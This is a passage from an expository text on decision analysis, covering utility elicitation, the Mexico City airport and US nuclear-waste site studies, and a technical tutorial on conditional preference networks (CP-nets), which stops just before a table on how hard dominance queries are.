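Keshavan Nair's answers at Woodward-Clyde passed this check at one level of retained earnings, but the check didn't test the rest of the curve. His first answer also became an endpoint of the next two lotteries, so an error in it would have affected his next two answers as well.

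McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, list this chaining among the faults of the standard methods. Another is that the utility curve changes with the probability used in the questions. They trace this to the *certainty effect*, the extra appeal of a guaranteed outcome, so they compare lotteries with other lotteries instead. The analyst might offer a 50 percent chance of $400, with nothing otherwise, and ask what chance of $1,000 would be as good. If the person says 28 percent, then 0.5 × u($400) = 0.28, so $400 has a utility of 0.56. Every question uses the same best and worst outcomes, and none depends on an earlier answer.

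Later evidence supports leaving certain outcomes out of the questions. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility describes choices well when outcomes are not close to certain, but fails near certainty for about 40 percent of their subjects. The older questions may do no harm for the other subjects.

A further method cancels the probabilities altogether. Fix a chance p, two reference amounts r and R with R larger, and a starting amount x₀. The person names an x₁ such that a gamble with chance p of x₁ and otherwise r is as good as one with chance p of x₀ and otherwise R. Expected utility then gives

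p[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p)[u(R) − u(r)].

The analyst repeats the question with x₁ in place of x₀, and the person names x₂. The right-hand side is unchanged, so the step from x₁ to x₂ is worth the same as the step from x₀ to x₁. This holds even if the person replaces p and 1 − p with distorted weights, as long as they use the same weights each time. But each question depends on the previous answer, which is one of the faults that lottery equivalents avoid.

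### Whether the preferences exist before the questions

Psychologists such as Paul Slovic went further, concluding from results like these that people often construct a preference as they answer, using whatever the question makes prominent. An official who gives health one weight when cost is a single item and another when cost is split into three may have had no weight in mind beforehand. On this view, the corrections can remove contradictions between answers, but there is no original preference to recover.

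Decision analysts can accept much of this, because they want people to think their preferences through. In 1975 Keeney described how a team might put several years of work into modelling a policy's consequences, and the decision maker might then spend perhaps a week weighing them. He doubted that anyone could sort out their preferences in their head in that time, and suggested moving a few months of effort from modelling to preferences. He listed clarifying the person's preferences as the first benefit of a utility function, and evaluating policies as the second. In the corporate case, he aimed to find and resolve differences among the directors rather than to reach a decision.

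This answers the objection that the questions change people's minds, since any serious discussion might do so, but it doesn't explain why the analyst's way of changing them is the right one. Bell and colleagues concede that bringing in an analyst may itself bias the outcome. Consistency also isn't enough to show which change is right, because the official whose weights for health are 0.6 and 0.475 can restore it by keeping either one or by accepting the corrected 0.7.

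Much therefore depends on whether different methods of careful questioning get the same answers from the same person. Agreement between people is weaker evidence. Keeney mentions a study in which Jeffrey Krischer used a questionnaire to assess utility functions for treating cleft lip and palate, covering cost, speech, hearing and appearance. The 89 clinicians and 30 parents differed little. They may have shared the same preferences, or the questionnaire may have led them to similar answers. Questioning each person by two methods, and comparing the results after they have resolved their own contradictions, would help show which explanation is right.

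### Airports for Mexico City

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the president on the capital's airport needs for the rest of the century. In *Airport Development for Mexico City*, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) describe the study they carried out that summer with Richard de Neufville of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The three consultants spent a total of 50 working days on it. F. J. Jauffred, who ran the ministry's centre for computation and statistics, and F. Dovali, who headed its airports department, directed the work.

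The first model compared ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights between sites. It used six attributes: cost, safety, airport capacity, noise, social disruption and access time (Keeney, 1973, *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*). The consultants adapted these attributes to cover effects over several decades and assessed a utility function for the country's director of airports.

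*Multiplicative Utility Functions* uses the airport problem to illustrate the independence conditions for additive and multiplicative forms. The director's utility function was multiplicative, with constants ranging from 0.60 for capacity to 0.10 for access time. The constants summed to 1.89, which makes K about −0.88, so the attributes were substitutes, as at Woodward-Clyde. The function represented one official's preferences, and people living under a flight path might have given noise a larger constant.

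A second model dealt with how the government should proceed. It added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course.

The ministry wanted to close the existing airport, which the city had surrounded, and build a new one at Zumpango, forty kilometres north. According to Borins, a scholar of public management who knew Raiffa at Harvard, Raiffa advised upgrading the existing airport before making a huge and irreversible commitment to Zumpango. Keeney wrote in 1975 that the work had a major impact on the ministry's advice to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear.

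The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction and the government revoked the expropriation in 2001. By then officials were considering two other sites, Texcoco and Tizayuca. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico had concluded that neither was better, and that this pleased neither site's supporters. A study by the same university in 1995 had ranked Tizayuca the best of six sites for the environment and Texcoco the worst.

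In 2014, President Enrique Peña Nieto announced a new airport at Texcoco. Construction was under way when the government cancelled it in late 2018, after a referendum. Felipe Ángeles International Airport opened in March 2022 at Santa Lucía, in the municipality of Zumpango. The old airport stayed open, and in 2025 it handled 44.6 million passengers, compared with 7.1 million at Felipe Ángeles.

Borins calls Raiffa's thinking prescient, because better avionics, limits on other flights and peak pricing let old airports handle far more traffic than planners had expected. The old airport's growth fits the advice to keep options open, but Mexico kept relying on the airport partly because opponents blocked the alternatives. Nobody knows how an airport opened at Zumpango in the 1970s would have performed.

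### Five sites for nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites for an underground store of radioactive waste and to recommend three of them for detailed study. Studying a site included digging exploratory shafts and could cost up to $1 billion, according to Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*. The department had first ranked the sites with three simple scoring methods. After many critical comments, it commissioned a full multi-attribute utility analysis.

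That analysis, published as Department of Energy (1986), treats the time before the store is sealed separately from the time after. Before sealing, the attributes cover deaths among workers and the public, damage to the environment and communities, and the costs of building the store and transporting waste. After sealing, they cover radioactive releases over 100,000 years.

| Site | Rock | Overall rank | Shortfall from the site above before closure | Rank on safety after closure | Chosen for study |
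|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Volcanic tuff | 1 | – | 4 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 2 | $1,119 million | 2 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 3 | $640 million | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 4 | $1,127 million | 1 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 5 | $2,552 million | 5 | Yes |

The dollar figures convert every effect before closure into money, but nearly all of the difference between sites comes from actual costs. The largest gap between any two sites on the other effects was equivalent to $158 million. After closure, all five sites looked exceptionally safe, and four were almost indistinguishable.

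Cost dominated partly because the department's earlier screening had removed sites that did badly on safety or the environment, but had not considered cost. The remaining sites therefore differed little in safety but by billions of dollars in cost. The department's guidelines required cost to be among the least important considerations before closure. But as the analysts pointed out, scaling constants don't measure importance, so such a rule doesn't determine how many dollars to give up for one fewer death.

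The analysts combined the two periods as

U = k_pre × U_pre + k_post × E(U_post), with k_pre + k_post = 1.

They translated the constants into deaths to make them easier to judge. Ten more cancer deaths among the public before closure lower U_pre by 0.2. A release of y times the legal limit in the first 10,000 years after closure lowers U_post by 52.6y. The two are equally bad when 0.2k_pre = 52.6y × k_post. If the constants are equal, y is about 0.0038. The Environmental Protection Agency's assumptions imply about 700 deaths for a release at the legal limit, so this smaller release would cause about 2.7. One death after closure then counts as much as about 3.8 deaths before it. If k_post is 0.99 and k_pre is 0.01, one death after closure counts as much as 372 before it.

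With the central estimates, the ranking in the table holds until k_post exceeds 0.99. The analysts concluded that only extreme assumptions would change it, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. Under pessimistic assumptions about safety after closure, Yucca Mountain loses first place once k_post passes about 0.21, where deaths before and after closure count equally. It drops out of the top three at about 0.35, where one death after closure counts as much as two before. That weighting isn't extreme, since under the guidelines, the department had to treat safety after closure as more important.

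On 28 May, Energy Secretary John Herrington announced that the president had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford (ExchangeMonitor, *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository*, 1986). His department also postponed work on a second repository indefinitely, which ExchangeMonitor described in its headline as endangering the whole programme.

Hanford was the hardest choice to defend, because it ranked last under every combination of optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. One defence was that cost should not decide the matter. If all sites cost the same and k_post, the weight on safety after closure, is below about 0.57, the top three are the ones the department chose. Above that, Richton replaces Hanford. If only health and safety count, the top three are the salt sites, so Hanford's place depends on its small effects on the environment and communities.

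Treating costs as equal also goes much further than giving them little weight. Hanford trailed Richton by $4,319 million before closure, and its advantage on everything except cost was worth at most $158 million. For Hanford to overtake Richton on effects before closure, the non-financial effects would have to count at least 28 times as much as in the analysis. The analysts valued a death among the public at $4 million, so that value would have to rise to more than $110 million.

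The department's other defence was that it was choosing a group of sites. If later research showed that salt was unsuitable, Richton and Deaf Smith could both fail for the same reason. Scores for single sites leave out this dependence. Among the five sites, only a group with Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one salt site covers three types of rock, so a strong enough preference for variety justifies including Hanford. But that preference doesn't explain why the department chose Deaf Smith instead of Richton, the highest-ranked salt site. The department also needed the argument about cost to justify that choice.

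Outside reviewers also questioned the model. A board of the National Academy of Sciences noted its heavy dependence on cost and thought the method was useful mainly "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision". Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, rebuilt the scales for effects before closure in a more quantitative form. The sites' utilities then spread further apart, and factors other than construction cost also influenced them. The dominance of cost therefore depended partly on how the analysts had built their scales.

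Congress ended the comparison in 1987 by amending the law to make Yucca Mountain the only site for further study. As Weiner and Quiggle observed, this made the analysis moot.

### Influence and the quality of decisions

In Mexico, according to Keeney, the analysis moved the ministry's advice away from its original plan. In the United States, the department published a ranking and then departed from it. Critics could still use the published ranking to see where the choice differed from the analysis and what judgements would be needed to justify the difference. This would have been much harder with the simple scores of 1984.

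Neither case shows whether the method led to a better decision. Nobody can observe what Mexico City would have decided without the consultants, and the US government never completed the studies that would have compared Hanford and Deaf Smith with Yucca Mountain. A sound choice can also turn out badly through bad luck. Even someone who knew all the results would need preferences to weigh cost against deaths or noise, and any method of obtaining those preferences would be open to the same distortions.

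Bell and colleagues say only that they hope systematic analysis leads to better decisions. They note evidence that it stifles people's imagination about options, and also evidence that it stimulates it. Repeated decisions would test the method more fairly. A hospital that orders blood every week could use a utility function in some weeks and the nurse's unaided judgement in others, then compare shortages and waste. The nurse would still have to say how much waste is worth accepting to avoid a shortage.

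## Writing and learning conditional preferences as a CP-net

Weights, midvalues and indifference probabilities are numbers, and the way an analyst asks for a number can change the answer. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) needs only rankings. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect their preference over its levels, then ranks its levels for each combination of the named attributes' levels.

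### Arrows and tables

A CP-net is a directed graph with one node for each attribute. If the preferred wine depends on the soup, an arrow runs from soup to wine, which makes soup a *parent* of wine and wine a *child* of soup. Each attribute has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' levels, and each row ranks the attribute's own levels. The graph looks like a Bayesian network, but its arrows show dependence between preferences rather than probabilities.

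The diner's net has one arrow and three rows:

| Attribute | When | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | always | fish over vegetable |
| Wine | the soup is fish | white over red |
| Wine | the soup is vegetable | red over white |

Each row holds ceteris paribus. Let u be a combination of levels of X's parents, and suppose the row for u puts level x above level x′. A ranking of outcomes *satisfies* this row if

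uxy ≻ ux′y

for every combination y of levels of the remaining attributes, where ≻ means "is better than". A ranking satisfies the net if it satisfies every row of every table. The net implies that one outcome is better than another if every ranking that satisfies it puts them in that order.

Together the three rows give the same order of dinners as before, fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ vegetable-red ≻ vegetable-white. Of the 24 possible strict rankings of four dinners, this is the only one that satisfies the net.

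### Why a parent's preference comes first

The two middle dinners each break one of the diner's preferences:

| Dinner, best first | Soup preference | Wine preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fish soup, white wine | kept | kept |
| Fish soup, red wine | kept | broken |
| Vegetable soup, red wine | broken | kept |
| Vegetable soup, white wine | broken | broken |

Breaking the soup preference is therefore worse than breaking the wine preference. Boutilier and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, because the diner never compared the importance of soup and wine. It follows from the soup row, where the diner prefers fish soup whatever the wine. That includes red, even though red is the less preferred wine with fish soup.

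A preference about one parent can even outweigh preferences about several children. Suppose the diner also wants white bread with fish soup and brown bread with vegetable soup. Fish soup with red wine and brown bread breaks two preferences, while vegetable soup with the same wine and bread breaks only one. The first dinner still ranks higher, because the two differ only in the soup and the diner prefers fish.

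With a longer chain of arrows, the net may not determine which of two dinners the diner prefers. In the dinner with a main course, the diner prefers meat, the soup preference depends on the main course, and the wine preference depends on the soup. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine violates the soup and wine preferences. Fish with vegetable soup and red wine violates only the main-course preference. Two rankings of the eight dinners satisfy the net, and they differ only in the order of these two dinners.

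The priority of parents misrepresents anyone who cares more about matching the wine to the soup than about which soup it is. Suppose a second diner ranks the dinners, from best to worst, as fish-white, vegetable-red, fish-red, vegetable-white. When asked which soup is better, this diner pictures each soup with the right wine and answers "fish". If the analyst enters that answer as an unconditional row, the net wrongly puts fish-red above vegetable-red. When the restaurant runs out of white wine, a program using the net will recommend fish soup with red. The analyst can avoid this mistake by asking about soup twice, once with each wine fixed.

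People may often mean something other than ceteris paribus. Da Silva Neves and Kaci (2009), in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, compared four ways to interpret a statement such as "I prefer fish to meat":

| Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | Every fish meal beats every meat meal |
| Ceteris paribus | A fish meal beats a meat meal that is otherwise the same |
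| Optimistic | At least one fish meal beats every meat meal |
| Pessimistic | At least one meat meal is worse than every fish meal |

The second diner's answer is true on the optimistic and pessimistic readings and false on the other two.

Thirty first-year psychology students in Toulouse ranked eight menus, made up of fish or meat, red or white wine, and cake or ice cream. They also compared 31 pairs, three of single items and 28 of whole menus. From each student's comparisons, the researchers extracted short statements, such as a preference for meat when the wine is red. For each way of reading these statements, they built a full ranking and compared it with the student's own. The optimistic and pessimistic readings fitted better than the strong and ceteris paribus ones.

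This result counts against taking people's casual statements as rows of a CP-net, but it isn't a clean test of CP-nets. Ceteris paribus statements usually leave some menus unranked, and the researchers filled these gaps with a rule that placed each menu as high or as low as the statements allowed. A poor fit could come from this rule or from reading the casual statements as ceteris paribus preferences.

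### Why a net without cycles is never contradictory

A net is *acyclic* if no path of arrows leads from an attribute back to itself. Boutilier and colleagues prove that some ranking satisfies every acyclic net, by building one:

1. If there is only one attribute, its single row is the ranking.
2. Suppose the claim holds for nets with fewer than n attributes, and take an acyclic net with n. At least one attribute X has no parents. Otherwise, someone could keep stepping from child to parent forever, and with finitely many attributes they would return to one they had already visited, which would be a cycle.
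3. For each level x of X, remove X from the net and keep only the rows that apply when X is at x. This leaves an acyclic net with n − 1 attributes, so some ranking satisfies it.
4. Put all the outcomes with the best level of X first, in the order found in step 3, then all those with the second-best level, and so on.

The row for X compares outcomes that differ only in X. These are in different blocks, and step 4 puts the blocks in the right order. Any other row compares outcomes with the same level of X. These are in the same block, and the ranking from step 3 orders them correctly.

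For the three-course dinner, this method ranks all four meat dinners above all four fish dinners. The diner's own ranking may differ, because the other ranking that satisfies the net places one fish dinner above the worst meat dinner.

### Cycles, indifference and clustering

The second diner's preferences need arrows in both directions between soup and wine. This diner prefers white wine if the soup is fish and red if it is vegetable, and prefers fish soup if the wine is white and vegetable soup if it is red. The net has a cycle, but it is consistent. It ranks both matching dinners above both mismatched ones, but doesn't determine which matching dinner is better.

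Reversing the two wine rows makes the net contradictory: fish-white ≻ vegetable-white ≻ vegetable-red ≻ fish-red ≻ fish-white. No ranking satisfies it, because each dinner would have to be better than itself. Someone who fills in the soup and wine tables on different days could easily produce such a net. Contradictions are also hard to detect in general. Laing (2020) notes in the doctoral thesis *Conditional Preference Networks* that telling consistent cyclic nets from inconsistent ones is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

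Of the 24 strict rankings of the four dinners, 16 satisfy an acyclic net and the other eight satisfy only a cyclic one. Even with cycles allowed, a CP-net can't single out every ranking, as Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2013) observe in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, the first paper on CP-nets, originally from 1999. Two attributes with two levels each allow only 16 different sets of rows, so some of the 24 rankings must share a net.

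Indifference can cause a contradiction without any cycle of arrows. Let attribute A have levels a and ā, let B have levels b and b̄, and write ~ for "is exactly as good as". Suppose A is the parent of B and the rows are

a ~ ā; if a, then b ≻ b̄; if ā, then b̄ ≻ b.

Then ab ≻ ab̄ ~ āb̄ ≻ āb ~ ab, so ab is better than itself. A third diner who says that either soup is fine as long as the wine matches is not indifferent between the soups ceteris paribus, because fish soup is better when the wine is white. A row can tie two levels without causing this contradiction if the children's rankings are the same under both. For example, the diner can be indifferent between two fish soups if white wine goes with both.

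The usual remedy for cycles and this kind of indifference is to *cluster* the attributes, replacing them with a single attribute whose levels are their combinations. The second diner then ranks the four soup-and-wine pairs directly. The third ties fish-white and vegetable-red for first place and the two mismatched pairs for last. Clustering works well for two attributes with two levels each, but clustering ten such attributes would produce one with 1,024 levels, which is the long list that the net was meant to avoid.

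Boutilier and colleagues mention web pages as a case where cycles may be more natural, since the best way to display one item can depend on how its neighbours are displayed, and vice versa. Elsewhere they found it hard to think of reasonable cyclic nets, because a cycle implies that all its attributes are equally important. That judgement seems hasty, since people choosing clothes or furniture often want items to match and may not treat either item as more important.

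### Finding the best outcome

For an acyclic net, a program can find the best outcome with a *forward sweep*. It orders the attributes so that parents come before their children, then sets each one to its best level given the levels already chosen for its parents. For the three-course dinner, it picks meat, then fish soup because the main course is meat, then white wine because the soup is fish. The number of steps is proportional to the number of attributes, even though each added attribute at least doubles the number of outcomes.

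The sweep also works when some attributes are fixed in advance. The program leaves those unchanged and sets the others as before. If the main course must be fish, the sweep picks vegetable soup and red wine.

We can show that the result is best by starting from any outcome with the required fixed levels and going through the attributes in the same order, changing each free one to its best level given its parents. Each change improves the outcome or leaves it the same, because everything else stays constant. An attribute's parents have their final levels before its turn comes, so the process ends at the same outcome wherever it started. That outcome is therefore better than every other one with the same fixed levels. If the diner starts from fish, fish soup and red wine, the first change gives meat, fish soup and red wine, and the last gives meat, fish soup and white wine.

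Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses the sweep to lay out medical records. A physician writes a CP-net for how to show six items: a CT image, an X-ray, a graph from a muscle test and notes from 2002, and an X-ray and notes from 2001. The physician would rather hide the CT image than show it. When the CT image is hidden, the best version of the 2002 X-ray is *segmented* (divided into regions). The 2001 X-ray should appear only if the 2002 X-ray does, and the 2001 notes only if the 2001 X-ray doesn't. There are 432 possible layouts, but the tables need only 13 lines when a line can cover several cases.

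The viewer's recent choices become fixed levels, and the program runs the sweep again after each one:

| Item | At first | Viewer zooms in on the top right of the CT image | Viewer then hides the 2002 X-ray | Viewer then opens the whole CT image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT image, 2002 | hidden | top right | top right | whole |
| X-ray, 2002 | segmented | plain | hidden | hidden |
| Graph, 2002 | shown | shown | shown | hidden |
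| Notes, 2002 | hidden | summary | summary | hidden |
| X-ray, 2001 | shown | shown | hidden | hidden |
| Notes, 2001 | hidden | hidden | shown | shown |

The sweep never changes a parent's value to suit a child whose value is fixed. If the viewer opens only the 2001 notes, the 2001 X-ray stays on the screen, although the physician prefers not to show both. Replacing the X-ray would violate a preference higher up in the net.

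Finding a best outcome is NP-hard when cyclic nets are allowed, according to *CPMetric* (2018), so no known method is fast for every net. But *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* (Gimenez and Mengin, 2023) identifies a class of cyclic nets, called conditionally acyclic, for which a program can efficiently find the best outcome with given fixed levels.

The sweep can also fail when a constraint rules out combinations instead of fixing levels. Suppose a diner prefers the more expensive soup, wine and dessert, each regardless of the other two, but can afford only two of the three. Three affordable dinners have two expensive items each, and the net doesn't rank any of them above the others. If a sweep stops when the money runs out, which of the three it returns depends on the order in which it lists the attributes. Laing notes that finding the best outcomes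 under arbitrary constraints requires dominance queries, which test whether the net implies that one outcome is better than another.

### Asking a person for a net

The most direct way to get a net is to ask which other attributes affect the preference over each attribute, then ask for a ranking for each combination of their levels. How long this takes depends mainly on the number of parents. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, show that an acyclic net with n attributes, m levels each and at most k parents per attribute has at most

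(n − k)mᵏ + (mᵏ − 1)/(m − 1)

rows. The first attribute in the order can have no parents, the second can have one, and so on up to k, which accounts for the second term. Each of the remaining n − k attributes can have k parents and so mᵏ rows.

Ten attributes with five levels each have 9,765,625 outcomes, but a net for them can be much smaller:

| Most parents per attribute | Most rows in the net |
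|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 206 |
| 3 | 906 |
| 9 | 2,441,406 |

A patient person could fill in 46 rows, but probably not 906. Most people would also find it hard to list the parents correctly, because they would have to notice every circumstance that could change a preference. A shop may describe its products with thousands of features, only a few of which matter to a given customer.

### Learning a net from questions

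A program can instead work out the arrows from simpler answers. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, study two kinds of question about attributes with two levels each. In a *membership query*, the program asks whether one outcome is better than another. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a whole net, and the user either accepts it or gives a comparison that the net gets wrong. To spare the user from inspecting a whole net, the program can get the same information by acting on its current net and waiting for the user to correct it. Koriche and Zanuttini mostly use *swaps*, pairs of outcomes that differ in only one attribute, because people find them easier to compare.

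Koriche and Zanuttini prove that equivalence queries alone aren't enough to learn acyclic nets efficiently. Suppose there are 1,024 attributes, and the preference over one of them reverses only when ten particular others are all present. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. If the program proposes a net in which the preference never reverses, the user can truthfully answer with the case in which all the attributes are present. The net is wrong about that case whichever ten matter, so the answer rules out none of the sets. Koriche and Zanuttini show that whatever moderately sized net the program proposes, some correction rules out only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The number of corrections needed can therefore grow faster than any polynomial in the number of attributes.

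Membership queries solve this problem by letting the program choose an informative comparison. In the paper's example, a household robot picks evening clothes for Susan. Each outfit has six attributes: coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes. Susan prefers a black jacket and black trousers. She wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white one if they differ. The robot has learned only that she prefers a black jacket.

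One evening the white trousers are in the wash. The robot picks a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, and Susan changes to the red shirt. The robot adds a row that puts red above white. At the next event only the white trousers are clean, so the robot picks a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, but Susan changes to the white one. Her shirt preference must depend on something that differs between the two evenings.

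The robot finds it by repeatedly halving the list. It first asks about an outfit with the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and everything else from the second. Susan doesn't prefer the red shirt with it, so those three items can't account for the change. The robot then switches the trousers as well, and now she prefers red. The trousers are therefore a parent of the shirt, and the robot splits the shirt row in two. It can find the jacket the same way after another correction.

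If the user's smallest net has r rows and a arrows, this method needs at most r + a + 1 equivalence queries and a⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, where n is the number of attributes. Susan's net has six rows and two arrows, so the robot needs at most nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. If her wardrobe had 1,000 attributes and the other 994 didn't matter, the robot would still need at most nine equivalence queries, but up to 20 membership queries. The guarantee assumes that her answers are always correct and fit an acyclic net. One wrong answer could lead the search to the wrong attribute.

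Alanazi and colleagues use two measures to set lower limits on how many swaps a program must ask about if it uses only membership queries. The *teaching dimension* is the number of answered swaps needed to single out the hardest net in a class when someone who already knows the net chooses the swaps. A program that doesn't know the net needs at least that many in the worst case. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers fits some net in the class. Any method that uses both kinds of query needs at least about 0.415 times that many queries.

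For ten attributes with two levels each, and with a preference in every row, their formulas give these values:

| Most parents per attribute | VC dimension | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | at least 19 | between 20 and 29 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 5,120 |

With no limit on parents, a program may have to ask about all 5,120 swaps. Suppose the true net has no arrows. After asking about every swap but one, the program still can't rule out that the last is an exception, because the net would remain acyclic if the attribute being swapped had the other nine as parents. A limit of one parent per attribute removes this possibility and cuts the worst case to fewer than 30 well-chosen swaps.

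For n attributes with m levels each and no limit on parents, the VC dimension is mⁿ − 1 and the teaching dimension is n(m − 1)mⁿ⁻¹. With a limit of k parents, the VC dimension is at least m − 1 times the maximum number of rows. This corrects an earlier bound by Koriche and Zanuttini, which fails for large k. Alanazi and colleagues also give a method that uses only membership queries and comes close to the lower limit on the number of questions. One version, for nets with at most one parent per attribute, tolerates some wrong or missing answers. Without equivalence queries, the number of questions can no longer grow only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, so irrelevant attributes add many more questions.

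### Learning a net from past choices

Many services never ask users about their preferences and only see what they choose. Laing points out that most methods for learning CP-nets from existing data assume comparisons between two outcomes, but someone on a film or shopping site picks one item from dozens or thousands. Her method scores each candidate net by how well it agrees with a history of such choices, then searches for an acyclic net with a high score. In her experiments, the learned nets agreed strongly with the true preferences and with later choices that weren't used for learning. The choices were simulated, though, so the experiments don't show whether real people's preferences fit a CP-net.

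Siler (2017), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices*, also learns from single choices among many outcomes, but assumes that the user picks the best one available. The forward sweep produces the best outcome, so if a diner who can have anything orders meat, fish soup and white wine, then meat must be the best main course, fish soup the best soup before meat, and white the best wine with fish soup. We can't tell from the order whether the wine depends on the soup, on the main course or on neither. Laing therefore warns that the method can return a net that fits every choice but has the wrong parents.

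Her review of earlier methods shows that statistics about choices can easily mislead. One method learned a Bayesian network from people's past choices and turned it into a CP-net, but statistical dependence is symmetric, unlike preferential dependence. In the first diner's orders, fish soup and white wine each make the other more likely, even though only the wine preference depends on the soup.

Another method tested for dependence by assuming that two frequencies would be equal if the attributes were independent. Laing checked this on a net with two independent attributes, X and Y, where x is better than x̄ and y is better than ȳ. The net implies five comparisons, and in three of them an outcome with x is preferred to one with x̄. Two of the three preferred outcomes have y, but only one of the three less preferred ones does, so the frequencies are 2/3 and 1/3 even though the data contain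 no errors. When she made X depend on Y, the frequencies were also unequal, at 1 and 1/2.

Some researchers have used real data. Laing reports that in 2018 Haqqani and colleagues learned CP-nets for journey planning that closely matched travellers' rankings and did better than methods that don't allow conditional preferences. Others tested recommendations for films and web services. Despite many such proposals, Laing knew of no practical use of CP-nets by 2020. She suggests this may be because learning a person's net is difficult, and because comparing two outcomes can take a long time even when the net is known.

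## Comparing two outcomes with a CP-net

The forward sweep finds the best outcome, but people often have to choose between two outcomes when neither is the best. If no table contains a tie and p and q are different outcomes, the net may imply that p is better, imply that q is better, or leave the pair *undetermined*, which means that some rankings that satisfy the net put p above q and others put q above p.

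### Improving flips

This example uses only the jacket, trousers and shirt that the household robot picks for Susan. As before, she prefers the jacket and trousers to be black, and she prefers a red shirt if those two match and a white one if they don't. An outfit written as black-white-red has a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt.

An *improving flip* changes one attribute to a level that its table ranks higher, given the current levels of its parents, and leaves the other attributes unchanged. Suppose the robot has to determine whether black-white-white is better than white-white-red. Starting from white-white-red, it can change the jacket to black, which gives black-white-red. The jacket and trousers now differ, so changing the shirt to white is also an improvement and gives black-white-white. Two improving flips lead from white-white-red to black-white-white, so black-white-white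 is better.

The order of the flips matters. The robot can't start with the shirt, because red is the better colour while the jacket and trousers match. If it starts with the trousers, it gets white-black-red and can no longer reach the target outcome, because no flip turns black trousers white.

For the same reason, no chain leads from white-black-red to black-white-white. No chain leads back either, because no flip turns a black jacket white, so the net doesn't determine which of the two is preferred. The eight outfits form 28 pairs, and chains of flips determine the preference in 24 of them. Each of the other four pairs compares an outfit with a black jacket and white trousers to one with a white jacket and black trousers.

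When the CP-net leaves a pair of outcomes undetermined, it doesn't mean that Susan is indifferent between them. White-black-red is undetermined against both black-white-white and black-white-red. If Susan were indifferent in both cases, she would also have to be indifferent between black-white-white and black-white-red, but she prefers the one with the white shirt.

### Why chains of flips are enough

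A chain from p to q proves that q is better. Each flip in the chain follows directly from a row of a table, so every ranking that satisfies the net agrees with it. Because rankings are transitive, they all place q above p. Boutilier and colleagues prove the converse for acyclic nets, that if no chain leads from p to q, the net doesn't imply that q is better.

1. Draw a graph with a node for each outcome and an arrow for each improving flip, pointing to the better outcome. Some ranking satisfies the net, and every arrow goes up in that ranking, so the arrows can't form a cycle.
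2. Add an arrow from q to p. This could complete a cycle only if a path already led from p to q, and none does.
3. Since the graph still has no cycle, we can rank all the outcomes so that every arrow goes up.
4. This ranking satisfies every row, because each comparison in a row is one of the arrows. It also puts p above q, so not every satisfying ranking puts q first.

Answering a *dominance query*, which asks whether the net implies that one outcome is better than another, therefore means searching for a path. The path may have to change an attribute that has the same value in both outcomes. In the three-course dinner, one such path leads from fish, fish soup and white wine to meat, fish soup and red wine. Red wine is better than white only with vegetable soup. The path therefore has to switch to vegetable soup while the main course is still fish, change the wine to red, change the main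 course to meat and then switch back to fish soup. That takes four flips, although the dinners differ in only two attributes.

With more attributes, there can be many more detours. Boutilier and colleagues describe nets in which 2k + 1 attributes form a line, each the parent of the next. For one pair of outcomes in such a net, the shortest chain has (k + 1)² flips, which is nine for five attributes and 2,601 for 101.

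### A weaker question that is easy to answer

An online shop that lists products for a customer only has to avoid putting a worse product above a better one. It doesn't need to know that each product is better than the next. An *ordering query* tests whether p may come before q, meaning that at least one ranking that satisfies the net puts p first.

For acyclic nets, a simple test often answers this. If p and q agree on all the ancestors of some attribute (its parents, their parents and so on) and p has the better level of that attribute, then p may come first. This is because the earlier method of ranking an acyclic net's outcomes in blocks can deal with the ancestors first and this attribute next. The two outcomes then stay in the same block until this attribute separates them, with p on top.

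The test takes time proportional to the number of attributes, and at least one of the two orders always passes. Both orders pass for Susan's undetermined pair, since one outfit has the better jacket and the other the better trousers. But an order can fail the test even though the net allows it. For example, the net doesn't rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine, so either dinner could be listed first. Only the main course meets the test's condition, so only the order with the meat dinner first passes.

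That gap doesn't matter when a program only needs to produce a sorted list. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the approved orders never conflict, so a program can sort m outcomes with n attributes in about nm² steps. For 1,000 products with 20 attributes, this is 20 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. Alternatively, the program can fix one sequence of attributes, with parents before children, and compare products on the first attribute where they differ.

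A program needs a dominance query to discard an option safely, because an ordering query is not enough. If the robot discards white-black-red because black-white-white may come first, it may discard the outfit Susan would choose.

### How hard dominance queries are

The difficulty depends mostly on the shape of the net. The first three rows below assume that each attribute has two levels, and the second row also assumes a fixed limit on the number of parents.

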